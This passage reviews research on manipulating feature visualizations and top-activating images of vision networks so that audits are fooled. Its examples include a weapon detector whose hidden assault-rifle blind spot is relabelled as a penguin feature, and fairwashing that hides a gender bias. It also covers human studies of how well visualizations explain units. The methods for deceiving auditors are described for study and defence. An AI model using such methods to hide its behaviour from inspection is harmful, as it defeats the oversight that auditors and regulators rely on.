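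The trend is worrying for auditors because the models that most need an audit tend to be large. But it was observed in a single design that takes 32-by-32-pixel images, so it can't be extended directly to models that take bigger images. ResNet-50 and ViT-L/32 are also large, yet they reproduced their targets much less exactly than the small-image networks did. How exactly a network can copy a target seems to depend more on its size relative to its input than on its size alone.

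How well the manipulation works also depends on the picture the producer chooses. Bareeva and colleagues tried a series of targets for the "gondola" unit of ResNet-18, with all other settings fixed. A plain grey image worked poorly. This grey is the average of the random starting images, so the slingshot and landing zones coincide, with no tunnel between them. The retraining then covers only a small ball around the grey image, and the search's random shifts and rotations easily push the image outside that ball. A plain pink image and a sketch of a dog also did worse than photographs. Among photographs, it didn't matter whether the network had seen the image in training. The best result came from an image of a bird on water, where the bird's outline resembles a gondola.

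According to the paper's abstract, the method can replace a faithful visualization with "arbitrary targets", but this experiment shows that claim is too strong for all but small networks. A producer probably wouldn't mind the restriction, because a blank picture would attract attention, while a photograph that resembles what the feature really detects in some way is a believable label and easier to produce. Many of the manipulated pictures contained fine-grained noise, but unmanipulated visualizations often do too.

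### The weapon detector

All of these units belong to the last layer, where a false picture would fool few auditors, so Bareeva and colleagues also built a case in which a hidden picture would matter. They trained a small classifier to detect weapons in images from the output of CLIP ViT-L/14's image encoder, a large vision transformer. In the training data, they labelled every assault rifle as "non-weapon". The detector recognized 99.30% of other weapons and classified all of the assault rifles in the test as non-weapons.

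They then looked for the direction inside the encoder that corresponds to assault rifles. They averaged the activations in one of the later layers over 27 clear photographs of rifles and subtracted the average over 500 random ImageNet photographs. The difference is the direction v that defines the feature. In the original network, the visualization of this feature clearly shows a rifle.

Bareeva and colleagues chose a photograph of a gentoo penguin as the new picture. The preservation term used a small fraction of ImageNet plus 200 photographs of rifles and 200 of penguins, and the retraining took about five minutes. The visualization then showed a different gentoo penguin with a similar pose and background. CLIP similarity to the chosen photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88, a larger increase than in any of the five networks above. They describe these figures as averages over 30 visualizations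 in one place and over 100 in another.

The feature still detected rifles after the retraining. Its AUROC for assault rifles was 1.00 both before and after, measured on 40 rifle photographs that the researchers had kept out of training, together with the ImageNet validation set. Its AUROC for gentoo penguins rose from 0.50 to 0.62, so the manipulation also made the feature somewhat sensitive to penguins in real images.

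The detector as a whole also behaved much as before. It still classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon. Its accuracy on other weapons fell from 99.30% to 98.04%, according to the conference version of Bareeva and colleagues' paper (another version has 98.18%), so the share of these weapons it missed nearly tripled, from 0.70% to 1.96%. That increase matters for a weapon detector, but an auditor who has only the manipulated model wouldn't know that it used to be better.

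Bareeva and colleagues then describe how a three-step audit of this detector would go. The auditor finds features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active for any one image. The auditor labels these features by their synthetic visualizations alone, and attributes the detector's output to them with a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the layers. In the original model, the auditor would find a feature with a picture of a rifle that pushes the detector towards "non-weapon", and would discover the false labels. In the manipulated model, the feature that pushes towards "non-weapon" has a picture of a penguin, which would not seem odd because a penguin is not a weapon.

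Bareeva and colleagues conclude that discovery becomes "effectively impossible". They drew this conclusion about a scenario and didn't test it on human auditors. It seems right for an auditor who follows only these steps, but it depends on assumptions that a real audit might not meet.

One assumption is that the auditor examines the exact direction that the producer manipulated. The researchers computed that direction from their own rifle photographs, while the auditor in the scenario gets directions from a sparse autoencoder. The two directions may be close but not identical, and it isn't obvious what the picture of a nearby direction would show. That picture would depend partly on the slopes of other features inside the tunnel, which the manipulation term doesn't control.

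The other assumption is that none of the images on which the auditor runs the attribution shows a rifle. If one does, the auditor will see that a supposed penguin feature determined the verdict on an image with no penguin in it, which should raise a question about the label. Looking at the real images that activate a feature most, the defence that Bareeva and colleagues propose, would raise the same question. An auditor who thought of showing the detector a few photographs of assault rifles wouldn't need to look inside the model, because it gets all of them wrong. The manipulation therefore protects the producer only as long as nothing leads the auditor to think of rifles, which is what the visualization was supposed to do.

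### Searches that the proof doesn't cover

The lemma applies only to plain gradient ascent, which hardly anyone uses on a large network. The Adam optimizer and the usual random shifts and rotations can each take the image off the straight path to the target, so the evidence that Gradient Slingshots works under these conditions is purely experimental. The experiments on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the two transformers all used Adam and random transformations, and the manipulation worked to the extent described above. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested every variant of the search.

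The producer also has to know roughly where the search will start, but this is usually easy to guess because standard software begins with noise that averages zero. If the auditor starts well outside the slingshot zone, the lemma's guarantee doesn't apply. The feature should still have its original slope there, so the search may reach an unmanipulated picture unless it enters the tunnel. The auditor also partly controls whether the step-size condition holds, since the auditor chooses ε after the producer has fixed γ.

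An auditor might also switch to a newer visualization method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO, a method designed to produce clear pictures for large modern networks. An image's Fourier coefficients record the strength of each wave and its phase, or position. MACO keeps the strengths fixed and adjusts only the phases during the search, to keep the result close to natural images. Since Gradient Slingshots depends on the search staying far from natural images, an auditor might hope that MACO would avoid the tunnel.

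Switching to another visualization method, MACO, did not undo the manipulation in the one test that Bareeva and colleagues report. They applied MACO to the ViT-L/32 network they had already manipulated, without retraining it for the new method. The pictures of the broccoli unit still matched a description of sea lions better than one of broccoli, and they looked like tiled versions of the earlier manipulated pictures. Bareeva and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since it comes from one unit in one network.

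## Can the real images that most activate a unit be changed as well?

A producer can also manipulate which natural images most activate a unit. An auditor might turn to these images because fooling circuits, silent units and Gradient Slingshots change a unit's synthetic visualization while its response to photographs stays almost the same. Zhou, Luo and colleagues, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, list top natural images among the usual means of interpreting units in vision models. Researchers have replaced these images across whole layers of a network, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

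A producer can replace the real images that most activate a unit only by changing how the unit responds to real images. If only a few images move up or down the activation ranking, the unit works largely as before and the new top images misrepresent it. If the whole ranking changes, the unit may have a new function, which the new top images represent correctly.

### Push-down and push-up

In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) retrain a trained network to minimize a weighted sum of two loss terms. One term keeps the network's output probabilities on the training images close to their original values. The other changes which natural images activate units most, and its form depends on the change the producer wants.

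In the *push-down* attack, the producer finds the ten photographs that most activate a channel and trains the model to reduce the channel's response to them towards zero. Other photographs then take their place, but the producer can't choose which ones.

The *push-up* attack gives the producer that choice. The producer picks a set of decoy images and wants them at the top of the ranking. With a(x) for the strength of the channel's response to image x, every pair of a decoy d and a training image x adds a penalty of

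max(0, a(x) − a(d))

which is zero once the decoy activates the channel at least as strongly as the training image. Nanfack and colleagues used 100 photographs of goldfish as decoys.

Push-down is too easy if it targets only one channel, because the producer could switch that channel off. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, switching off one channel lowered accuracy by 0.2%, and a push-down attack on a single channel lowered it by 0.04%. Nanfack and colleagues therefore concentrated on attacking all channels of a layer at once, because switching them all off would ruin the classifier.

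### Three ways to measure the change

*Kendall's tau* measures how much a unit's ranking of photographs has changed. One ranks a large set of photographs by the unit's response before the attack, ranks them again afterwards, and checks for every pair whether the same photograph is still ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose the ranking was A, B, C, D and is now B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs have kept their order and one has switched, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means the order is unchanged, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

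*CLIP-delta* measures how different the new top images look. It uses three averages of CLIP similarity: among the original top images (s₁), between the original and the new ones (s₂), and between the original ones and the original top images of other channels (s₃). The score is

CLIP-delta = (s₁ − s₂) / s₃

The score is 0 if the new images resemble the old ones as closely as the old ones resemble each other. With made-up values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, the score would be 0.30.

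Neither score shows whether the unit's old function has moved to another unit. Retraining could satisfy the push-down term by swapping two channels, so that the one that detected rifles now detects mosques and vice versa. An auditor who looked through the whole layer would still find a channel that detects rifles. Nanfack and colleagues call this the *whack-a-mole* problem. To check for it, they compare a channel's original top images with the new top images of every other channel in the layer and take the highest similarity. They divide this by the highest similarity between that channel and any other before the attack. A ratio clearly above 1 would suggest that the function had moved. They calculate a similar score from Kendall's tau.

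### Results for push-down and push-up

The table gives averages over all channels of the attacked layer in AlexNet. Its first row is a control in which the researchers retrained the network without attacking it.

| Attack and layer | Accuracy | Kendall's tau | CLIP-delta | Whack-a-mole ratio (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, conv5 | 56.5% | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Push-down, conv5 | 56.2% | 0.530 | 0.249 | 0.963 |
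| Push-up, conv5 | 56.3% | 0.654 | 0.150 | 0.962 |
| Push-down, conv4 | 56.2% | 0.548 | 0.205 | 0.974 |
| Push-down, conv3 | 56.1% | 0.573 | 0.127 | 0.963 |
| Push-down, conv2 | 56.3% | 0.612 | 0.056 | 0.994 |
| Push-down, conv1 | 56.1% | 0.682 | 0.043 | 0.996 |

In conv5, the last convolutional layer, push-down replaced nearly all of the top five images in the channels that Nanfack and colleagues inspected. One channel's top images changed from terriers to barrels, and its tau was only 0.072, so hardly any of its old ranking remained. Another channel's changed from peacocks to green snakes and a tree frog, but its tau was 0.639, and the new images still have something in common with the old ones.

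A tau of 0.530 means that about 76% of pairs kept their order (ignoring ties), compared with about 98% in the control. This is a large change in behaviour for an attack that is supposed to alter only the explanation. But tau is a poor measure of whether a unit still detects a concept. Suppose 1% of the photographs show rifles and a rifle detector ranks all of them first. If retraining moved the rifle photographs to the bottom and kept the rest in order, tau would still be 0.96, because only about 2% of pairs consist of a rifle and something else. If retraining instead shuffled the other photographs and left the rifles on top, tau would drop almost to zero, although the unit would still detect rifles perfectly. AUROC for a named concept would distinguish these cases.

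Push-up put goldfish among the top images of many channels that used to respond to other things. In an earlier version of the paper, released by Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues in 2023, eight of ten randomly chosen channels had at least one goldfish in their new top images, and six had mostly goldfish. Other images that share traits with goldfish also moved up. The retraining therefore seems to have taught the channels to respond to goldfish-like images in general, not just the 100 decoys.

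The results on photographs outside the training set support this. When Nanfack and colleagues ranked ImageNet's validation images, goldfish appeared among the top images there too. The push-down attack carried over less completely. Every channel they checked lost at least one of its original top five validation images, but channels lost all five only where tau was low and CLIP-delta was high. An auditor who brings their own photographs may therefore still see some of the original concept after a push-down attack.

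The early layers were much harder to manipulate. In conv1 the CLIP-delta was only 0.043, and the new top images showed much the same colours and edges as the old ones. Nanfack and colleagues suggest that this is because an early layer has few or no weights before it that the retraining could adjust, and because all later layers depend on its filters, so large changes would destroy information the classifier needs. The early layers' resistance offers little protection in an audit, because detectors for whole objects such as rifles tend to be in later layers. The attack also worked on a late layer of EfficientNet, a more modern network, with a tau of 0.503, a CLIP-delta of 0.262 and an accuracy of 77.5%.

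Nanfack and colleagues found little sign of the whack-a-mole problem. The most suspicious case was in conv5, where channel 163's new top images resembled the original top images of channel 193. But before the attack, channel 193's top images already resembled channel 90's slightly more closely than that, so the layer already contained a near-duplicate of channel 193.

This check compares one channel with one other channel in the same layer, so it would miss a function that the retraining had spread over several channels. The network gives almost the same answers as before, so it must still hold the information it needs to recognize terriers somewhere. Nanfack and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may be imperfect. An auditor who wants to know whether the concept is gone from the layer would have to examine directions as well as single channels.

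### The synthetic pictures stayed the same

Push-down and push-up hardly affected the synthetic visualizations. The most common change in conv5 was a faint, gradual variation in brightness or colour across the pattern. Nanfack and colleagues suspect this is because the attack mostly alters the weights of the attacked layer, which comes after several steps that shrink the image. One channel's synthetic picture still suggested cats, although most of its top natural images were now goldfish. Gradient Slingshots has the reverse effect.

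Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that synthetic pictures are more robust, because they had not tried to change those pictures. The result does show that a unit's synthetic picture and its top natural images can differ almost completely, even though both are supposed to show what activates the unit most.

### Fairwashing

The third attack hides a bias from an auditor. Nanfack and colleagues imagine a producer whose model treats groups of people differently, and a regulator who inspects the top natural images of the model's units. Even without group labels, the regulator might notice, for example, that a unit's top images show almost only men. The producer has these labels and uses them to retrain the model until the top images look balanced.

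The attack by Nanfack and colleagues makes each unit's average response, and the average of its squared response, similar for the two groups. They found that balancing only the strongest activations failed on images outside the training set. The network's outputs, and therefore its bias, stay close to the original.

Nanfack and colleagues tested this on AlexNet's second-to-last layer with about 14,000 photographs of people labelled for gender, a quarter of which they kept for testing. They found the relevant units with MILAN, a system that writes a short description of a unit from its top natural images. In the 2023 version of the paper, there were 200 such units, all with descriptions containing a word such as "faces", "skin" or "people". After the attack, these units responded much more similarly to the two gender groups, and fewer of them had top images dominated by one gender. In one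 unit, the ratio of the minority gender to the majority among the top 30 images almost doubled. The effect was strongest where the original imbalance was severe and each photograph showed few people.

The model's accuracy went from 56.45% to 56.56%. Nanfack and colleagues measured its bias on the three ImageNet classes that describe people. The middle column below shows the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, in how often the model predicts the class, correctly or not. The last column shows the gap, also in percentage points, in how often it recognizes photographs that belong to the class.

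| Class | Gap in predictions | Gap in recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 → 3.14 | 76.92 → 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 → 1.90 | 12.34 → 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 → 0.24 | 5.26 → 5.26 |

The bias barely changed, and by far the largest gap, for baseball players, is still above 73 points. The paper reports that the gaps changed by at most 1% and 4% in relative terms, but these figures match the gaps only as percentage points, since the prediction gap for bridegrooms shrank by 29% of its original size. Some of the recognition gaps look like fractions of very small groups (5.26% is 1 in 19, for instance), so a single photograph may change a gap by several points.

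After the attack, the 200 units do respond more evenly to men and women, so their new top images reflect a real change. But an auditor would be wrong to infer from them that the model is fair. The fairness scores don't show where the remaining bias comes from. It may come from the layer's other units, which the attack did not target, or from combinations of the 200 that matching each unit's averages doesn't remove. Nanfack and colleagues attacked all 200 together because they worried that biases would otherwise transfer from one unit to another. The attack works only if the auditor has no gender labels, since an auditor with labels could measure the gaps in the table directly.

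### ProxPulse changes both kinds of picture

An auditor who looked at both synthetic pictures and top natural images would notice a mismatch after any of the attacks so far. Three of the same researchers, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), then developed *ProxPulse*, an attack that changes both at once. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, they describe it as the first to do so.

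ProxPulse retrains the network so that a unit responds very strongly to a chosen photograph and to all images that differ from it only slightly. Training repeatedly finds the image in this small neighbourhood to which the unit responds least, and increases the unit's response to it. The search for a synthetic visualization can then reach this region of very high activation, and photographs that share traits with the chosen one rise to the top of the ranking. As in push-down and push-up, a second loss term keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original network.

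Nanfack and colleagues used the same two photographs as targets for all channels in a layer, because some synthetic pictures changed little when they used only one. Afterwards, almost all the synthetic pictures in the layer showed the same pattern, and most channels shared the same top natural images. An auditor would find this suspicious, just like the identical pictures that silent units produced, but could no longer tell the channels apart using either synthetic pictures or natural images.

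| Network and layer | Accuracy | Kendall's tau | CLIP-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | 56.5% → 56.0% | 0.746 | 0.364 |
| AlexNet, conv4 | 56.5% → 55.7% | −0.276 | 0.282 |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 80.3% → 79.6% | −0.377 | 0.126 |

Accuracy also fell by less than half a point in DenseNet-201 and ResNet-152, two larger networks. In AlexNet the drop was spread over most of the 1,000 classes, so an auditor would not find a few classes that had become much worse.

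Tau differs greatly between layers. In conv5, about 87% of pairs of photographs kept their order, more than after push-down or push-up in the same layer. In conv4, only about 36% did, so the order of most pairs reversed. The classifier presumably still works because the retraining adjusted the later layers to the new responses at the same time.

This supports Bareeva and colleagues' objection that ProxPulse may change what a unit does as well as its visualization. Nanfack and colleagues themselves say that the conv4 channels have probably changed their behaviour, but in their results table they count a lower tau as a stronger manipulation. A very low tau would be a warning sign for a producer who wants to hide a working rifle detector, because the unit may no longer detect rifles and its new picture may be accurate.

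The objection is weaker for conv5, where the top images changed more and the overall ranking changed less. Even there, tau can't show whether a given unit still detects the same concept. Bareeva and colleagues tested this for Gradient Slingshots by measuring AUROC for the hidden concept, which makes their evidence of concealment stronger. But an audit could fail whether or not a unit still detects its original concept. If a conv4 channel has stopped detecting rifles and the network still recognizes them, another part of the network must be detecting them, and an auditor can't tell which part from a layer full of identical pictures.

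### Circuits as a second look

A picture of a unit doesn't show how the network computes the unit's response. Some researchers therefore look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce that response approximately. Nanfack and colleagues find circuits with a pruning method by Hamblin and colleagues. It gives a score to every kernel, the small grid of weights that connects a channel to one in the next layer. The score is the average over the kernel's weights of

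|w · ∂f/∂w|

where w is a weight and f is the unit's response. A high score means that a small proportional change to the weights would affect the response strongly. The method keeps the kernels with the highest scores and removes the rest. Nanfack and colleagues call the share that remains the *sparsity*, so 1 means the complete network and 0.3 means that 30% is left.

ProxPulse mostly left these circuits intact, although the researchers had expected it to disrupt them. In the circuit for one conv5 channel, at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer were the same before and after the attack. For ten random conv5 channels, the ranking of the kernels also stayed close to the original. When the researchers reduced the sparsity to 0.3 and made a new synthetic visualization of the conv5 channel, its original picture came back.

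The false picture thus seems to depend on many weak connections, which pruning removes, while the stronger connections still carry the original function. This partly answers the objection by Bareeva and colleagues, because the old mechanism is still present. It doesn't fully answer the objection for conv4, where the average tau was negative even though the circuit that Nanfack and colleagues show from that layer also kept at least half of its channels. Apparently the weak connections can together greatly change a unit's response to ordinary photographs, even though each has a low score.

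### CircuitBreaker

Nanfack and colleagues' second method, *CircuitBreaker*, attacks circuits. It changes which parts of the network seem to produce a unit's visualization and behaviour, while keeping both roughly as they were. To preserve the visualization, it uses the ProxPulse term with the unit's original visualization as the target. Another term penalizes the network whenever a kernel that used to be important scores higher than one that was not.

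They applied this to ten channels in each of three AlexNet layers, one channel at a time. The pruned circuits still reproduced each unit's response about as well as before, at least when they kept more than half of the network, and accuracy hardly changed. But the circuits now consisted of different channels, and most of their synthetic pictures had changed too. An auditor who traced a unit back through the network would explain how it works differently, although its output was much the same.

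It is less clear how much the circuits changed. The 2024 paper describes the old and new kernel rankings as weakly correlated. But the version that Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky published in 2026 under the same main title reports that the correlation fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6, so a good deal of the original ranking remained.

CircuitBreaker also became less effective when it had to change several circuits at once. When Nanfack and colleagues targeted 30 channels of conv4 together, accuracy fell from 56.52% to 55.83%. Of the two circuits they show, one changed noticeably and the other hardly at all. The layer has 256 channels, so a producer who didn't know which circuits the auditor would examine would have to change many more than 30.

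### Corrupted probe images

A unit's top natural images also depend on the photographs the auditor uses, so a developer who supplies those photographs can manipulate the result without changing the model. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, imagine an auditor who looks for units that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor can't collect suitable images for every task and relies on the developer's. The developer alters some of them too slightly for anyone to see.

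Srivastava and colleagues tested two methods that describe a unit's responses in words, MILAN and Network Dissection. Network Dissection compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people or another model have labelled, and picks the label with the greatest overlap.

Even random noise can change a unit's description. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the pixel range to all the images and ran them through VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognize places. In its last convolutional layer, MILAN's descriptions changed for 28.7% of the units, while Network Dissection's changed for about 6%. Such noise can arise in transmission, so an auditor might get a different description of a unit even if nobody has tampered with anything.

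Deliberate changes worked far better. For each unit, Srivastava and colleagues altered images to weaken the unit's response wherever the original concept appeared and strengthen it wherever another concept appeared. They changed fewer than 10% of the images, and no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. Network Dissection then gave a different label to more than 95% of the tested units in the later layers of VGG16 and ResNet-50. In one example, they changed a unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering about 4% of the images.

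Making a unit take on a label chosen in advance was harder. With slightly larger changes to the pixels, this succeeded for 57% of units in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 but only 32% in the last stage of ResNet-50. Because the procedure adapts the images to one unit at a time, its success rates come from separate attempts, and a single altered dataset would not necessarily mislead the auditor about most of a layer.

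In VGG16, Srivastava and colleagues could change every label for an object, object part, scene or material, but labels for colours and textures were more robust. The rifle detector would therefore be easier for the producer to manipulate than a unit that simply responds to a colour.

Measuring the model's accuracy on the supplied images would probably not reveal the changes. In Srivastava and colleagues' test with MILAN, even the strongest corruption lowered accuracy by less than 2%. But the attack fails if the auditor collects the photographs independently, because the producer has to alter the images before the auditor uses them. Collecting them independently would not help against push-up, which alters the model's own responses. In that attack, goldfish also appeared among the top validation images.

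## Do feature visualizations mislead in networks nobody has manipulated?

Feature visualizations can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. A visualization of a class activates most layers differently from photographs of that class. People who study a unit's visualizations can predict its response to photographs better than chance, but they usually do better after studying photographs that activate the unit. Newer methods make more natural-looking pictures, and one, MACO, helped people more than the standard method did.

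### How a network processes its own visualizations

A fooling circuit works by sending photographs and search images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in ordinary networks, and they designed a sanity check to test this. If a visualization shows what makes a unit respond to cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. For example, a unit that responds to paws should respond to both.

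Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1, using units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. In each of 138 layers and sublayers, they then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the activations from two images were. This method ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and compares the two rankings, giving 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They used a sample because the largest layer has 802,816 activations, and they estimate that a full comparison of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

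A raw correlation is hard to interpret because even unrelated photographs may activate a layer in somewhat similar ways. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed each result on a scale between two baselines:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the correlation between photographs of a class and visualizations of it, s is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and d is the correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.40, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.30, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization 0.31. The score is then (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other. A score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues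 left out a few layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01.

The scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. For most of the network, a cat photograph was only about as similar to a cat visualization as to a photograph of a pizza.

The rise at the end is weak evidence in the visualizations' favour. The search changes the image until the class's unit responds strongly, so the layers just before that unit should respond somewhat as they do to a photograph of the class. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers may have arisen along different paths through the network.

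The low scores in the earliest layers are not strong evidence against the visualizations either. These layers respond to edges and simple textures, and a picture could have unnatural colours or edges and still show a cat. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences, but object that the similarity is also low in many middle layers. They argue that a picture that explains how the network processes photographs should match those photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

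To test whether the scores are low simply because visualizations are unusual images, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. Even the NINCO photographs, which show objects outside the ImageNet classes, resembled others of their own class far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that an ordinary shift in the type of image can't explain the low scores, unless visualizations differ from ImageNet photographs much more than NINCO photographs do.

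This control compares unusual photographs with each other, while the original check compares photographs with a different kind of image. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would not mean that a picture is misleading, because people can easily see what a drawing shows.

An unreliable visualization could still pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. The visualization would pass because the network processes it like the photographs, but a person would probably label the unit "cow". Top natural images always pass because they are photographs, and they could lead to the same mistake.

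The check also covers only last-layer units of one network, and an auditor mostly needs pictures for hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports this as a claim about the paths that images take through Inception-V1, but it doesn't show that people would mislabel the units. A picture crowded with dog snouts might activate the middle layers differently from any photograph of a dog and still lead an auditor to the correct label, "dog". Testing whether pictures lead people to correct conclusions requires experiments with people.

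### Can people predict a unit's response from its pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units from many layers of Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then tried to pick which of two new photographs activated it very strongly rather than very weakly. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either synthetic visualizations, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or natural images chosen for their extreme activations. The standard version showed nine images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least.

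| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with natural images | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 participants) | nine highest, nine lowest | 92% | 82% |
| Second (23 participants) | nine highest, nine lowest | 91% | 72% |
| Second (23 participants) | one highest | 73% | 64% |

Participants in the first experiment performed close to chance without reference images, so the synthetic images did help them, but photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The size of the photographs' advantage is less certain than its direction, since it was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other under the same conditions.

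Borowski and colleagues also looked at whether participants' lack of expertise or the random choice of units could explain the weak results with synthetic pictures. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than laypeople. Hand-picked units, like the attractive examples in publications, produced slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. Photographs still worked better than synthetic pictures for these units.

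The reference photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images, which is true of most audits. But the reference and test photographs also both came from ImageNet's validation set, so the experiment doesn't cover the case in which synthetic pictures should be most useful, when the auditor's photographs lack the concept that the unit detects.

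### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A participant can solve the first task without knowing exactly what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually still choose the right photograph. Supporters of synthetic visualizations claim that these images are better for telling such possibilities apart, because the search adds only what raises the activation.

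Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye should choose the copy in which the eye is visible.

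Fifty people recruited online did the task in each of five conditions. They were right 67% of the time with nine synthetic images (68% according to the paper's abstract) and 60% of the time with no reference images. They were right between 66% and 67% of the time with top natural images, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of image, so there was no sign of the special advantage that supporters claim for synthetic images.

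All the pictures helped participants surprisingly little. A simple rule that ignores the unit, always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, was right about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only covered squares of one size, and some units were much easier than others. One easy unit seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern clearly visible in its reference images. But an auditor deciding whether a unit detects rifles or the people holding them faces much the same problem as these participants, and can't rely on a picture to resolve it.

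### Larger and newer models

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and the standard visualization method was developed largely on that network. Newer networks might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network could, for example, use separate units for things that a smaller one has to combine in a single unit.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no such improvement. They repeated the first task, with two photographs at opposite extremes, on 767 units from nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

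With top natural images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. None of the newer models was easier to understand than Inception-V1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than natural ones in every model tested with both, and they tended to help less in more accurate models. Part of this decline may come from the visualization method, although the researchers adjusted its main settings for each model. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them.

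Feature visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples were significantly more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still much better.

The most worrying result for an auditor is that accuracy with synthetic pictures fell close to chance in the two networks Zimmermann and colleagues tested on a harder version of the task. The standard version uses the test photographs that activate a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The harder version uses slightly less extreme photographs, with the stronger one taken from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy also fell sharply with natural images, which they tested on still harder versions too.

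A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. If people can't use the synthetic pictures to recognize that such a photograph activates the unit strongly, they have learned about only a tiny part of the unit's behaviour from them. An auditor may care about a larger part, because a photograph of a rifle might activate a unit strongly enough to affect the network's answer without being among the few images that activate it most.

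These experiments also suggest what it would cost to check an auditor's pictures by testing people. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. That might be affordable for an important audit, but many current networks have more units, and the test would also have to cover directions, which none of the three studies tested people on.

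### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some feature visualizations mislead because the unit is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. One unit in Inception-V1, for example, responds to both animal faces and car bodies. A common explanation is *superposition*. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, it can spread each concept over several units, so each unit helps represent several concepts.

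Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for cat faces, 8 for car bodies and 7 for rifles. A search for the strongest activation will probably end at a cat face, whichever random image it starts from. The auditor then labels the unit "cat" without learning that it also responds to cars and rifles. More generally, Borowski and colleagues note that images with extreme activations may leave out features that produce, for example, only 70% of the highest activation.

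Photographs don't necessarily solve the problem. If the dataset contains at least nine cat photographs that activate the unit above 8, the top nine photographs will all show cats. The auditor would have to look further down the ranking to find the cars, and further still to find the rifles.

An auditor can generate several pictures at once and reward them for differing from one another. Borowski and colleagues and the occlusion study both used such sets, so a lack of variety doesn't explain why synthetic pictures did no better than photographs. The pictures can also differ without covering every concept, for example by showing only cats in several colours and poses.

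In the comparison of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether mixed units might explain the results of their harder task. If a unit responded to one concept at its highest activations and to another at slightly lower ones, a picture of the first concept would not help in recognizing the second. They looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they thought this explanation unlikely. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule it out, because a unit could respond to both cats and cars with overlapping ranges of activation that add up to one smooth curve.

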